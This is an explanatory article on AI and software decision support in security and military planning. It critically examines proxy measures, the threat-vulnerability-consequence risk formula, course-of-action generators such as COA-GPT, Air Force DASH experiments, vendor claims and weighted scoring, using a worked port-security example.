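# Automated decision support in security planning: choosing a set of options with AI

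## What these systems do and where they are used

Security planning means deciding in advance how to protect people, places and interests against deliberate harm. Examples include a defence ministry choosing which ships to buy, a military headquarters planning an evacuation, and a port authority deciding which gates to guard tonight. Planners nearly always have more worthwhile measures to choose from than they have money or staff to carry out, and attackers or smugglers can watch and adapt. Planners have relied on calculation to help with these decisions since the 1950s, and on software for most of that time.

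An *option* is one measure, programme or plan that a planner could choose; decision theorists also call it an "alternative". For example, a port's security manager could buy a container scanner, add a patrol boat, raise a fence or retrain the gate guards. She will probably choose several of these and pay for them from one budget. Together, her choices form a *set of options*, or portfolio. A set should be judged as a whole because the value of each option depends on the others. A second camera adds little to a gate that already has one, and a scanner is no use without a crew to open suspicious containers.

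A *decision-support system* is software that processes data and gives information, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. *Delegation* means letting the system settle part of the decision. The port can delegate by rule, with a written instruction for guards to open every container above a certain score. It can also delegate in practice, when the shift supervisor stops reading past the top line of the screen. Delegation in practice is not recorded, so an organisation may not know how much of it occurs.

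### Three levels of planning

At the level of policy and budgets, planners choose which capabilities to buy. These decisions are rare and expensive, and their effects last for years. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a tool for this work in the Brazilian armed forces. The tool is still a concept, with no prototype. It would gather the cost, schedule, performance and risk of each candidate system from vendors' proposals and the records of similar projects. It would then compare the systems, repeat the comparison with different budgets and delays, and give the decision-maker a summary that states its assumptions.

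At the operational level, a commander chooses a *course of action*, the military term for an outline plan to accomplish a mission. The commander may have weeks or hours to choose. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that armies give the work to a staff because no commander can absorb all the incoming information about the enemy, friendly forces, terrain and supplies. Each section of the staff handles part of it and reduces that part to a judgment. Thunderforge, the American example, is software meant to summarise planning documents, draft plans and play rival courses of action against each other in automated wargames, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025).

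Routine allocation means deciding where patrols go each day, which containers crews open and which alarms staff check in person. At a port, a scheduling program might take the available boats and crews, the tides and the list of arriving ships, and produce a patrol plan every morning. There are hundreds of these small choices and no time to deliberate for long over any one, so software can do more here than in other kinds of security planning. The repeated decisions also produce records to learn from, but these are incomplete because patrols can only record smuggling in the places they visit.

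Choices at one level limit the choices at the next. If last year's budget paid for two boats, even the best patrol schedule can use only those two.

### Four kinds of tool

An *optimiser* takes a list of options with a cost and a value for each, the limits the choice must respect, and a formula for scoring the possible choices. It returns the set or schedule that scores best within those limits. For a problem as small as the port's, it can guarantee that no affordable combination scores higher. The guarantee covers only what the formula measures, so if nobody entered a value for keeping the ferry terminal open, the program counts no loss from closing it.

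A *simulation* tests a finished plan but does not propose one. It uses rules for how ships, guards and intruders behave to play out events, often thousands of times with different random draws, and reports how often each result occurs. For example, a patrol plan might intercept the intruder in 700 of 1,000 runs. Errors come from the rules, such as one that makes the intruder always take the shortest route.

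A *trained predictor* is a statistical model fitted to a large set of past cases. Given a new case, it returns a score, such as the probability that a container holds contraband or that a face matches a photograph. Its scores are unreliable when new cases differ from the past ones or when the past records were skewed. When true cases are rare, even a fairly accurate predictor can produce mostly false alarms.

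A *language model* is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text, such as GPT or Claude. A *language-model agent* adds software that lets the model search databases, run other programs, keep notes and work through many steps. The agent takes documents and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a brief, a list of options or a draft order, or sometimes takes an action such as querying a database. Braga and colleagues contrast this with the older arrangement, in which a classifier identifies a target, another system estimates its position, and an officer combines the results by hand, a step the agent would take over.

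*IFPV* (2026) describes a design in which four agents (a Pathfinder, an Analyst, a Planner and a Validator) share the work of turning a commander's intent into a sequence of actions for several platforms. It reports 19.4% better mission success than a language model that plans in a single step. Because this comparison is with a weaker language-model method, it does not show how the design would perform against a human staff.

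The errors of language models are harder to see than an optimiser's missing value. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve invented staff documents and asked for a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff states its problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and the best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of models, the briefs contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, and 33% of those that the planner had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to spot because there is no wrong sentence to find. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, so it does not show whether people would do better. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor.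 They tested the models on a single prompt, and a system that works in several steps might score differently.

### One word for different risks

Salespeople, journalists and officials call all of these tools "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recommends avoiding the term in the debate as far as possible, because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. The paper compares two products used in intelligence work. Clearview AI searches a huge collection of faces, so the worries are false matches and bias by appearance. Primer's software transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech. A speaker's appearance hardly matters there, but the software could make a harmless local expression look suspicious.

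The four kinds of tool above also fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may not fix another. Better training data may fix a predictor but won't help an optimiser that lacks a value for the ferry terminal. Checking every sentence of a brief drafted by a language model catches invented claims but not omissions.

The argument is limited because decision-support systems share some problems. Wood and colleagues list several, including automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. These problems lie with the user, so changing the tool won't necessarily remove them. Products also mix different kinds of system. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform for combining sensor data, lets users ask questions in plain English, but it relies partly on image recognition, so an officer may get a confident answer based on a doubtful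 match in a satellite photograph.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices. It distinguishes the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system, which consists of agents together with their operators and organisation. Good results for the model do not carry over to the agent or the deployed system. An agent selects its own sources and may keep a memory between sessions, so it can behave differently a few months after testing even if nobody has announced a change.

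### From systems analysis to language models

Much of the method comes from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force in its early years. In the 1950s its analysts developed *systems analysis*. They compared the cost and results of whole ways of doing a job, including the bases, tankers and crews, whereas an older study might have compared only a new bomber with the old one. Robert McNamara, who became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought RAND analysts and their methods into the Pentagon's budget process.

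RAND's Paul Davis (2012) writes in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* that authors there had complained for half a century about how badly analysis dealt with uncertainty. He thinks hedging against surprises is worth more than the last bit of fine-tuning for the case everyone expects.

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. According to Wood and colleagues, the early ones ran on decision trees, long chains of branching questions to which the builders gradually added expert knowledge. Machine learning later shifted the work from writing rules to training on data.

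US policy on buying weapons came to require an *analysis of alternatives*, in which a study team compares at least three feasible alternatives on cost, schedule, performance and risk before a costly investment. The rule makes it harder for a programme office to study only the option it prefers, but a team can still fill out the list with two weak alternatives.

Older planning tools required numbers and structured tables, but tools built on language models can take documents directly. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, announced the Thunderforge contract, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands due to receive the system first. By July 2026 GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for language models, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to the Pentagon's own count, reported in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards,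 2026).

Agent Network followed in June 2026. It builds on command software from Palantir, whose work also underpins the Maven Smart System. In the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The officials promise rigorous testing, but the release includes no test results.

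### A ladder of delegation

How much a tool decides is separate from what kind of tool it is. Engineers who study automation have used graded scales to measure this since the 1970s. A six-level scale is enough for security planning, and the port's container inspections serve as the example here.

| Rung | What happens at the port | What the supervisor still settles |
|---|---|---|
| The tool describes | The screen shows each container's origin, weight and route | What the options are, and which to take |
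| It lists options | The program sets out several inspection plans in no order | Which plan is best |
| It ranks them | The program puts the day's containers in order of suspicion | How far down to go, and whether to trust the order |
| It recommends one | The program names a single inspection plan | Whether to accept it |
| It acts unless vetoed | The plan goes to the crew in ten minutes unless the supervisor cancels it | Whether to step in |
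| It acts alone | The plan goes to the crew at once | The rules beforehand and the review afterwards |

Official descriptions often leave a system's level of automation unclear. The Department of War says that Agent Network gives commanders options and "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* quotes officials as saying that the agents will recommend courses of action, with people in supervisory roles. Listing options and recommending them are two levels apart, and "supervisory" could mean either approving an action or being able to veto it. Both accounts may well be true of a network with many agents, so it makes sense to ask about each task separately.

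Braga and colleagues match an agent's level of autonomy to the type of work. Administrative agents would have the most freedom to query data but could only write reports. Operational agents could propose courses of action for the commander's approval. Tactical agents could raise alerts and make suggestions, but a person would directly control anything that affects a weapon. Rules on human control tend to focus on the step from advice to action, which makes sense for weapons. But a procurement report that leaves out a good candidate can affect a navy for thirty years without ever reaching that step.

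A program that only ranks options can still determine the outcome. Suppose the port's program ranks 400 containers and the crew has time to open 12. The crew starts at the top, as people do with search results, so the ranking in effect determines which 12 are opened and which 388 pass through, even though the supervisor formally makes every decision. Nobody asks why the thirteenth container scored slightly lower than the twelfth, though a small change in how the program treats country of origin might have swapped them. The crew could test the ranking by also opening a few containers at random from further down, but contraband is rare, so it might take months for the comparison to be meaningful.

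Longer lists strengthen the effect. In an Air Force experiment that Henley (2025) describes, machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. A person or a program has to shorten a list of that size before a commander sees it.

Wood and colleagues draw on journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts to describe Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranked people by risk score and flagged those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. It computed the scores from data such as phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal action, but if the operator works from such a list, the ranking determines which names they review.

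## Setting the objectives and generating the options

Before software can compare ways of protecting the port, someone has to decide what the protection is for. The director might say the purpose is to "keep people safe and cargo moving". A program can't use that until planners turn it into objectives, a scale for measuring each one, and limits that no acceptable option may break.

| Objective | Scale |
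|---|---|
| Fewer people harmed in attacks | Expected deaths and serious injuries a year |
| Less contraband getting through | Share of smuggled consignments that the port stops |
| Little delay to cargo | Average hours that a container waits |

The port also has three hard limits. It can spend $10 million on new measures this year, the ferry terminal must stay open from 6 am to 10 pm, and no guard may work more than 12 hours at a stretch.

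Planners can trade objectives against each other at rates set by the weights, but they can't do this with limits. If the budget limit is $10 million, the optimiser excludes a plan that costs $10.1 million however many lives it would save, and the plan won't appear in its report. It therefore makes sense to set few limits and to rerun the program with each one slightly loosened. If another $100,000 would buy a large gain, the director should know that before she treats the budget as fixed.

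The share of contraband consignments that the port stops is hard to measure because nobody knows how many get through. Any figure is an estimate, and a poor one unless crews open some containers at random. Planners are therefore tempted to measure something easier.

### When a proxy replaces the aim

A proxy is a quantity that planners measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. For the port, an obvious proxy is the number of containers opened. In an eight-hour day, the inspection crew can open 12 mixed loads at 40 minutes each, or 24 single-product loads at 20 minutes each. Suppose contraband is hidden in one in 100 mixed loads and one in 1,000 single-product loads. Opening mixed loads then finds an average of 0.12 consignments a day, and opening single-product loads finds 0.024. An optimiser that maximises containers opened will choose single-product loads, which doubles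 the daily count but reduces finds by four fifths.

The same thing can happen in a military campaign when planners measure success by the number of targets struck. Suppose the aim is to stop an army from supplying its front, and there are enough aircraft to hit either 20 parked trucks or the two bridges that all the supplies cross. The trucks score 20 and the bridges score 2, so the optimiser correctly picks the trucks by that measure. A commander who follows the count will think the campaign is going well while the remaining trucks still carry supplies across the bridges.

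In a milder case from the US Army Research Laboratory, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested a language model on planning a simulated attack across a river. The mission was to cross by several bridges, destroy the hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. The scoring rules list no points for seizing the objective. A plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 10 enemy units, loses 4 and stops short of the objective would therefore score 180, while one that gets 10 across, destroys 6, loses 4 and takes the objective would score 120.

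The score still covers much of the mission, which included crossing the river and destroying the enemy. But a plan can score well despite its losses. The model's plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI methods, even though they lost more friendly units. The scoring rules assume that losing a friendly unit is exactly as bad as destroying an enemy unit is good, and whether the model's plans were better depends on that assumption.

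Planners can test a proxy measure by trying to write a plan that scores well on it but fails to achieve the purpose it stands for. If they find one in five minutes, an optimiser will probably find it too.

Sometimes a proxy is the best measure available, and the honest course is to say what it is. US federal homeland security grants were supposed to be allocated according to risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that population counts were mostly used as a proxy for risk, and recommended that the grant-making agency say so openly. The review also found that the department's analysts concentrated on the harms that are easiest to quantify and paid little attention to how an attack changes the way people behave afterwards, which may be what the attackers want most.

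### The risk formula

To measure harm to people, the port must estimate how much to expect at each site. Security agencies often use the formula *risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*. Threat is the probability that someone attacks the site within a year. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does.

For the ferry terminal, the port's analysts estimate a threat of 0.02, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 200 people killed or seriously injured. Multiplying these gives 2 people a year. For the fuel dock the figures are 0.01, 0.3 and 300, which gives 0.9, so the terminal ranks first. These results are expected values, or averages of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, and in most years nobody would be hurt at either place.

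The formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence" divides a vague question into parts that different people can answer. Intelligence officers can estimate the threat, engineers the vulnerability and doctors the consequence. But the method goes wrong when analysts multiply the three numbers as if they were independent. Cox (2008) lists this among several basic faults of the method in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*.

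Suppose guards cover the fuel dock well on two nights in three, when an attack would succeed with probability 0.1, and badly on the third, when the probability is 0.7. The analysts' figure of 0.3 is the average over all nights. But an attacker who has watched the dock will choose a night when it is badly covered. The vulnerability should then be 0.7, which raises the risk to 2.1 and ranks the dock above the terminal.

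Threat also changes when the port reduces vulnerability. If a new fence cuts the terminal's vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.1, the formula gives a fall in risk there from 2 to 0.4, and in the total for the two sites from 2.9 to 1.3. But if the attackers go to the dock instead, the terminal's risk drops to zero, while the threat at the dock rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and the risk there to 2.7. The fence then spares 0.2 people a year, rather than the 1.6 the formula predicted. If the attackers give up altogether, the total falls to 0.9, which is lower than the formula predicted. The planner can't tell from the three numbers alone which outcome to expect.

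Cox also objects to using the scores to divide a budget. A score estimates a site's risk, but a buyer needs to know how much of that risk each measure would remove. If $1 million would reduce risk by 0.1 at the terminal and by 0.4 at the dock, the money should go to the dock, even though the terminal has the highest score. Adding up the scores of several sites is also unreliable, for instance when a group that can carry out only one attack is counted as a threat to all of them.

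The deepest disagreement is about whether a defender can estimate the probability of an attacker's choice at all. Supporters of the formula say that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, whether the event is an attack, a storm or a burst pipe. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker, unlike a storm, can respond to the assessment. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. Even if the experts were careful and well informed, their ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose.

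A second example in the paper shows that secrecy does not remove the difficulty. An attacker can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The usual analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

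Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and he carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail, so he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting partly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can discover, which the formula does not include. If his research could change his estimate of the odds only slightly, he would choose B anyway and the usual advice would be right.

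These invented cases refute the claim that the formula is generally a safe guide to spending, but they do not show how often real agencies have gone wrong by using it. The National Research Council's committee, which looked at actual practice, accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for organising information. But apart from the models for natural disasters, it found none of the department's methods yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. One of them, the Terrorism Risk Assessment and Management model, began at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which was satisfied with it. The committee thought the model needlessly complex and wanted outside experts to review it.

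The committee and the formula's critics both recommend replacing fixed attack probabilities with models in which the attacker responds to the defence. The committee also thought it more promising to compare measures than to combine every danger into one figure. A port can follow this advice with little effort by keeping the three headings as a worksheet for each site and asking how much harm each measure would prevent if the attacker kept the same target, switched to another or gave up.

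### From a commander's intent to a list of plans

Once the objectives and limits are written down, a staff generates options through discussion and experience, while COA-GPT, the planner in the river-crossing test, generates them with a language model.

The researchers first write a standing instruction. It tells the model that it assists military commanders, and it includes short extracts from doctrine on forms of attack and defence. It also contains a template for the answer and the only two commands that the model may give. One orders a unit to move to a point on the map and fight whatever it meets on the way, and the other orders it to attack a particular enemy unit.

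The commander then supplies the mission in a sentence or two, a description of the terrain (here a river and four bridges, with coordinates), and a list of every known unit with its type and position. One version of the system also accepts a map image. Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a summary and one command for each friendly unit. In the summary, the model must apply the standard military tests for a course of action to its own plan, explaining why the plan is feasible within the time and resources, acceptable in its risks, suited to the mission and clearly different from the other plans.

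Ordinary software draws the plan as arrows on a map. The commander replies in plain language, and the model revises the plan. In the experiment, the replies were fixed in advance. The first reply was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. After approval, the program runs the plan repeatedly in a simulator and reports the score and losses.

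Goecks and Waytowich tested this with versions of GPT-4 in a modified copy of the computer game *StarCraft II*. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average score even without human comments. With comments, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert. The expert steered the units throughout the battle, while the model gave one set of orders at the start. That is a strong result for a model with no training on the scenario, but the comments contained good tactical advice, so part of the improvement came from the people who wrote them. The scenario was also easier because most enemy units drove to fixed positions and waited.

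By July 2026 the Army had taken COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for the exercise Project Convergence Capstone 6. An Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes an interface that lets leaders at several levels draw their intent on a shared map. The laboratory calls the system a testbed for studying how soldiers and AI work together. The release gives no measurements of plan quality. Researchers can swap the system's components freely, so the 2024 scores may be weak evidence of how well the soldiers' version performed.

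*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a larger design based on published doctrine. A language model would read the written order from higher headquarters and extract the stated tasks, the constraints and the required end state. It would also infer tasks that the order leaves out, such as securing the road needed to reach a hill. Other models would combine terrain, weather and sensor reports into a map of the enemy, with solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for units whose positions the software has guessed from enemy doctrine. The system would then generate plans, play each against the enemy's most likely course of action, and recommend one based on its chance of success, expected losses and reliability.

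Nobody has tested the whole design, and its first step, mission analysis, looks difficult. Park and his co-authors say this stage needs more precision than any other because errors there lead to flawed plans. In the MA-Bench tests, models included only a third of the points that a planner had to infer. If the same model generates the plans and predicts the enemy's, an error about terrain or tactics might also appear on both sides of the wargame and go unnoticed.

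The paper claims that, given the right data, current AI can generate all possible courses of action. This can't literally be true except for tiny problems. The river crossing had 14 friendly ground units and four bridges, which gives 4<sup>14</sup>, or about 268 million, ways to assign units to bridges before anyone chooses a target. Every generator samples from a space like this, and the prompt, the list of commands and the training data determine which parts it samples.

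### What the Air Force experiments measured

The best-known evidence on machine-made options comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in 2025. In the second, DASH-2, six companies and one in-house team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that includes the unit that hosted the experiment.

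That is about 300 solutions per problem, or five hours of reading for an officer who gives each one a minute.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, told reporters that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but that the machine's plans weren't all fully viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that called for an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A reviewer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that. If checking took two minutes a plan, the ten machine plans would need 20 minutes of an expert's time, more than the 16 minutes the staff spent writing their three.

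Henley is more favourable, reporting that the tools were about as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be right, because the human plans also had errors. The tools were still unsettled after two weeks of work, since a single change could have improved them that much.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, using tools from six companies and an in-house team alongside staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of them viable and tactically valid. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes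 the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, on how much this could improve decisions in war.

The comparison sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. The Air Force has not published results for the other tools or the best human team. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results also inflates its score. If six tools each had a true success rate of 80% and each wrote 20 plans, the top one would score about 90% by chance alone. Luck of that size would not explain the 49-point gap, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to score below 97% next time.

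Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company's developers had also normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The "under a minute" figure excludes that work, which someone in a real headquarters would have to repeat whenever the reports changed.

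The people were working outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also covered space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers put everyone under time pressure and replaced the classified systems that staff normally use with unclassified approximations. Ohlund answers that the tools had no experience of the scenario either, and that both the people and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages. He has a point, since wars also produce unfamiliar problems. The best tools also had an advantage because they did not forget parts of the briefing, as people did under stress. But the 48% comes from tired people working on unfamiliar problems, and experienced staff would presumably do better on problems they knew.

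"Viable" is also a low standard. According to War on the Rocks, it means that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces, so a viable plan can still waste aircraft or leave a base exposed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. DASH-3 also included weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, only in part. The simulation couldn't handle it, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

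Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a headquarters produces an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a good tool with well-prepared data can give a hurried staff usable first drafts very quickly. To support a broader claim, the Air Force would have to report every tool's results, count the preparation time, and have judges rate the quality of plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

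### Claims for systems in service

There is less public evidence about the systems that commands are now receiving than about DASH. Agent Network, the Pentagon's project for turning intelligence into options for commanders, will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Officials have not explained how the agents generate options or how many they discard before a commander sees the rest.

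Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model, as DefenseScoop reported when the prototype contract was announced. Its promoters repeat a figure of 36%, but they apply it to different things. Scale AI's product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, gives it as the gain in speed for mission analysis. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page about Thunderforge, gives it as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time". If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, doing it in 36% less time shortens planning by only 9%.

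*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that also promotes Scale AI's e-book on the subject, attributes the figure to independent tests by "a leading defense research organization". The tests reportedly used control groups and found the work equal or better in quality. They would be good evidence if a named organisation had published a report giving the number of teams, the tasks and the method of judging quality. Without these details, the 36% remains the vendor's claim. Other promised features are still plans. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write for Scale AI that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight.

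### Checking the list

Planners can check a list of options themselves, whichever tool produced it. They should first check that each option is feasible, using a separate calculation based on the hard limits, because a model that missed a limit when it wrote the plan may miss it again when asked to check. The port's two boats and their crews can provide 32 boat-hours a day. A plan that keeps one boat at the ferry terminal around the clock and the other at the fuel dock for 12 hours needs 36, so it is not feasible. The staff should then ask which conditions the tool had no data on, as with cloud in DASH-2. At the port, these might include fog or a crew member's expired licence.

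The options kept on the list should differ in substance. Tools can produce hundreds of plans that vary only in timing or in a single assignment, and a language model can give two near-copies very different names. To check for this, the planner can set out who does what and where in each plan, then calculate the share of assignments that differ between each pair. This measure is rough, since moving one boat may matter more than swapping ten guards. Writing the main idea of each plan in one sentence also helps. If the same sentence fits two plans, the planner can drop one.

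Every list should also include "do nothing", meaning that the port carries on as it is. The analysts estimate that 2.9 people a year would then be harmed at the terminal and the dock together. Comparing each measure with this option shows what the measure adds. A tool might never propose doing nothing. COA-GPT's instructions required a command for every friendly unit, and both available commands were forms of attack. The model could perhaps have sent a unit to the spot where it already stood, but the instructions did not suggest holding back or waiting, even though the extracts from doctrine covered defence and withdrawal.

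The hardest check is to look for options that the tool could not have produced. Planners can read the tool's commands, its catalogue of measures and its prompt, and write down what lies outside them. They can also ask a few colleagues to draft options before anyone opens the tool's list, which also keeps those colleagues in practice. If a port's tool chooses from a catalogue of equipment and training, its list will never include moving the queue of ferry passengers away from the public road, an option the terminal manager might think of in a minute.

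After these checks, the port's list looks like this:

| Option | Cost | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Container scanner with a crew | $6 million | Tool |
| Third patrol boat with a crew | $4 million | Tool |
| Fence at the ferry terminal | $3 million | Tool |
| Moving the ferry queue | $2 million | Terminal manager |
| Retraining the gate guards | $1 million | Tool |
| Do nothing | $0 | Planner |

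The five measures together cost $16 million, and the port has $10 million.

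## Scoring and ranking the options

The list above deals mainly with two sites. The director now wants a comparison for the whole port, including the computer network that controls its cranes and gates. The terminal manager is moving the ferry queue with her own money, and the staff replace the other measures with six broader ones at new prices. They estimate how much each of the six would cut the loss from an attack by sea, by land or through the network.

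| Measure | Cost | Cut if by sea | Cut if by land | Cut if by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coastal radar | $7 million | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B. Patrol boats | $5 million | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C. Container scanners | $4 million | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| D. Control-network backup | $4 million | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| E. Perimeter sensors | $3 million | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| F. Response training | $2 million | 15% | 15% | 15% |

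The staff assume that an attack would cause the port the same loss by any route. They estimate that an attack, if it happens, has a 0.5 probability of coming by sea, 0.3 by land and 0.2 through the network, though nobody knows the true figures.

### The weighted sum

A *weighted sum* multiplies an option's result on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the products. Here the criteria are the routes and the weights are their likelihoods, so perimeter sensors score 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 17. The radar scores 30, the boats 25, the scanners and the training 15 each, and the network backup 12.

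The radar's score means that it would cut the loss from an attack by 30% on average. If a sea attack caused twice the loss of the others, the staff would have to double the weight for sea, because the weights must reflect likelihood times loss. The ranking does not account for price, and choosing several measures within $10 million takes a further calculation.

Some options can never rank first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Perimeter sensors beat container scanners only if a sea attack is more likely than a land attack, but then the radar beats the sensors. No set of likelihoods can therefore put the sensors first, even though no other measure matches them on every route. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, point out that the same is true of four of eleven plans for a hospital emergency department.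 This is harmless when the weights are likelihoods and the planner wants the lowest average loss from a single measure. But when the weights express values, she might prefer a balanced compromise that a weighted sum will never rank first.

### What a weight refers to

Weights that express values are harder to set because the criteria have different units. Planners usually convert each criterion to a scale from 0 for the worst option on the list to 100 for the best.

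Suppose the director is comparing schemes for guarding and inspection. The best and worst differ by 0.2 in people harmed a year and by ten hours in the average time a container waits. She says that safety is three times as important as delay, so the staff set the weights at 0.75 and 0.25. Sparing 0.2 people then counts three times as much as saving ten hours, which makes sparing one person equal to cutting the average wait by 150 hours. Someone then adds a scheme that spares two people a year compared with the worst. The scale for harm now covers a difference of two people instead of 0.2, so the same weights make sparing two people equal to saving 30 hours, or 15 hours each. The implied value of sparing a person has fallen by nine tenths, although the director's priorities haven't changed.

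*Swing weighting* avoids this by asking about gains of a stated size. The director imagines a scheme with the worst figures on both criteria and chooses which figure she would raise to its best first. She chooses safety, where the gain is 0.2 people, and gives that swing 100 points. She gives the ten-hour swing 25 points by comparison, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a new scheme widens the safety range to two people, that swing is ten times as large and should get 1,000 points. The weights become about 0.98 and 0.02, and each person still counts for as much as before.

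The choice of range can change which option ranks best. Boresta and colleagues, who also studied clinic appointments, asked language models to rate the importance of patients' waiting, staff idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. They turned the ratings into weights and divided the three totals by 120, 60 and 60 minutes to make them comparable. With one of their sets of weights, the best schedule has 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. If waiting were also divided by 60, the best schedule under the same weights would have 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime.

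In defence procurement, a seller may also supply the scoring tool. *Using Strategic Planning in Support of Defense Acquisitions* (Murphy and Beach, 2010) recommends the Force Matrix Model, a Lockheed Martin product, for evaluating purchases such as a new fighter. The paper considers only equipment and sets aside changes in doctrine or training, so a ministry that followed it would not score those changes as alternatives to buying the aircraft.

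### How far a weight can move

The port's likelihoods are guesses, so the staff should find out how wrong those guesses would have to be to change the ranking. To do this, they raise the network's share while keeping the ratio of sea to land at 5 to 3.

| Network share | A. Radar | B. Boats | C. Scanners | D. Backup | E. Sensors | F. Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 17 | 15 |
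| 30% | 26.3 | 21.9 | 13.1 | 18 | 14.9 | 15 |
| 40% | 22.5 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 24 | 12.8 | 15 |

The backup moves from last place to first. If *n* is the network's share, the backup scores 60*n* and the radar scores 37.5(1 − *n*), so their scores are equal when *n* is about 38%.

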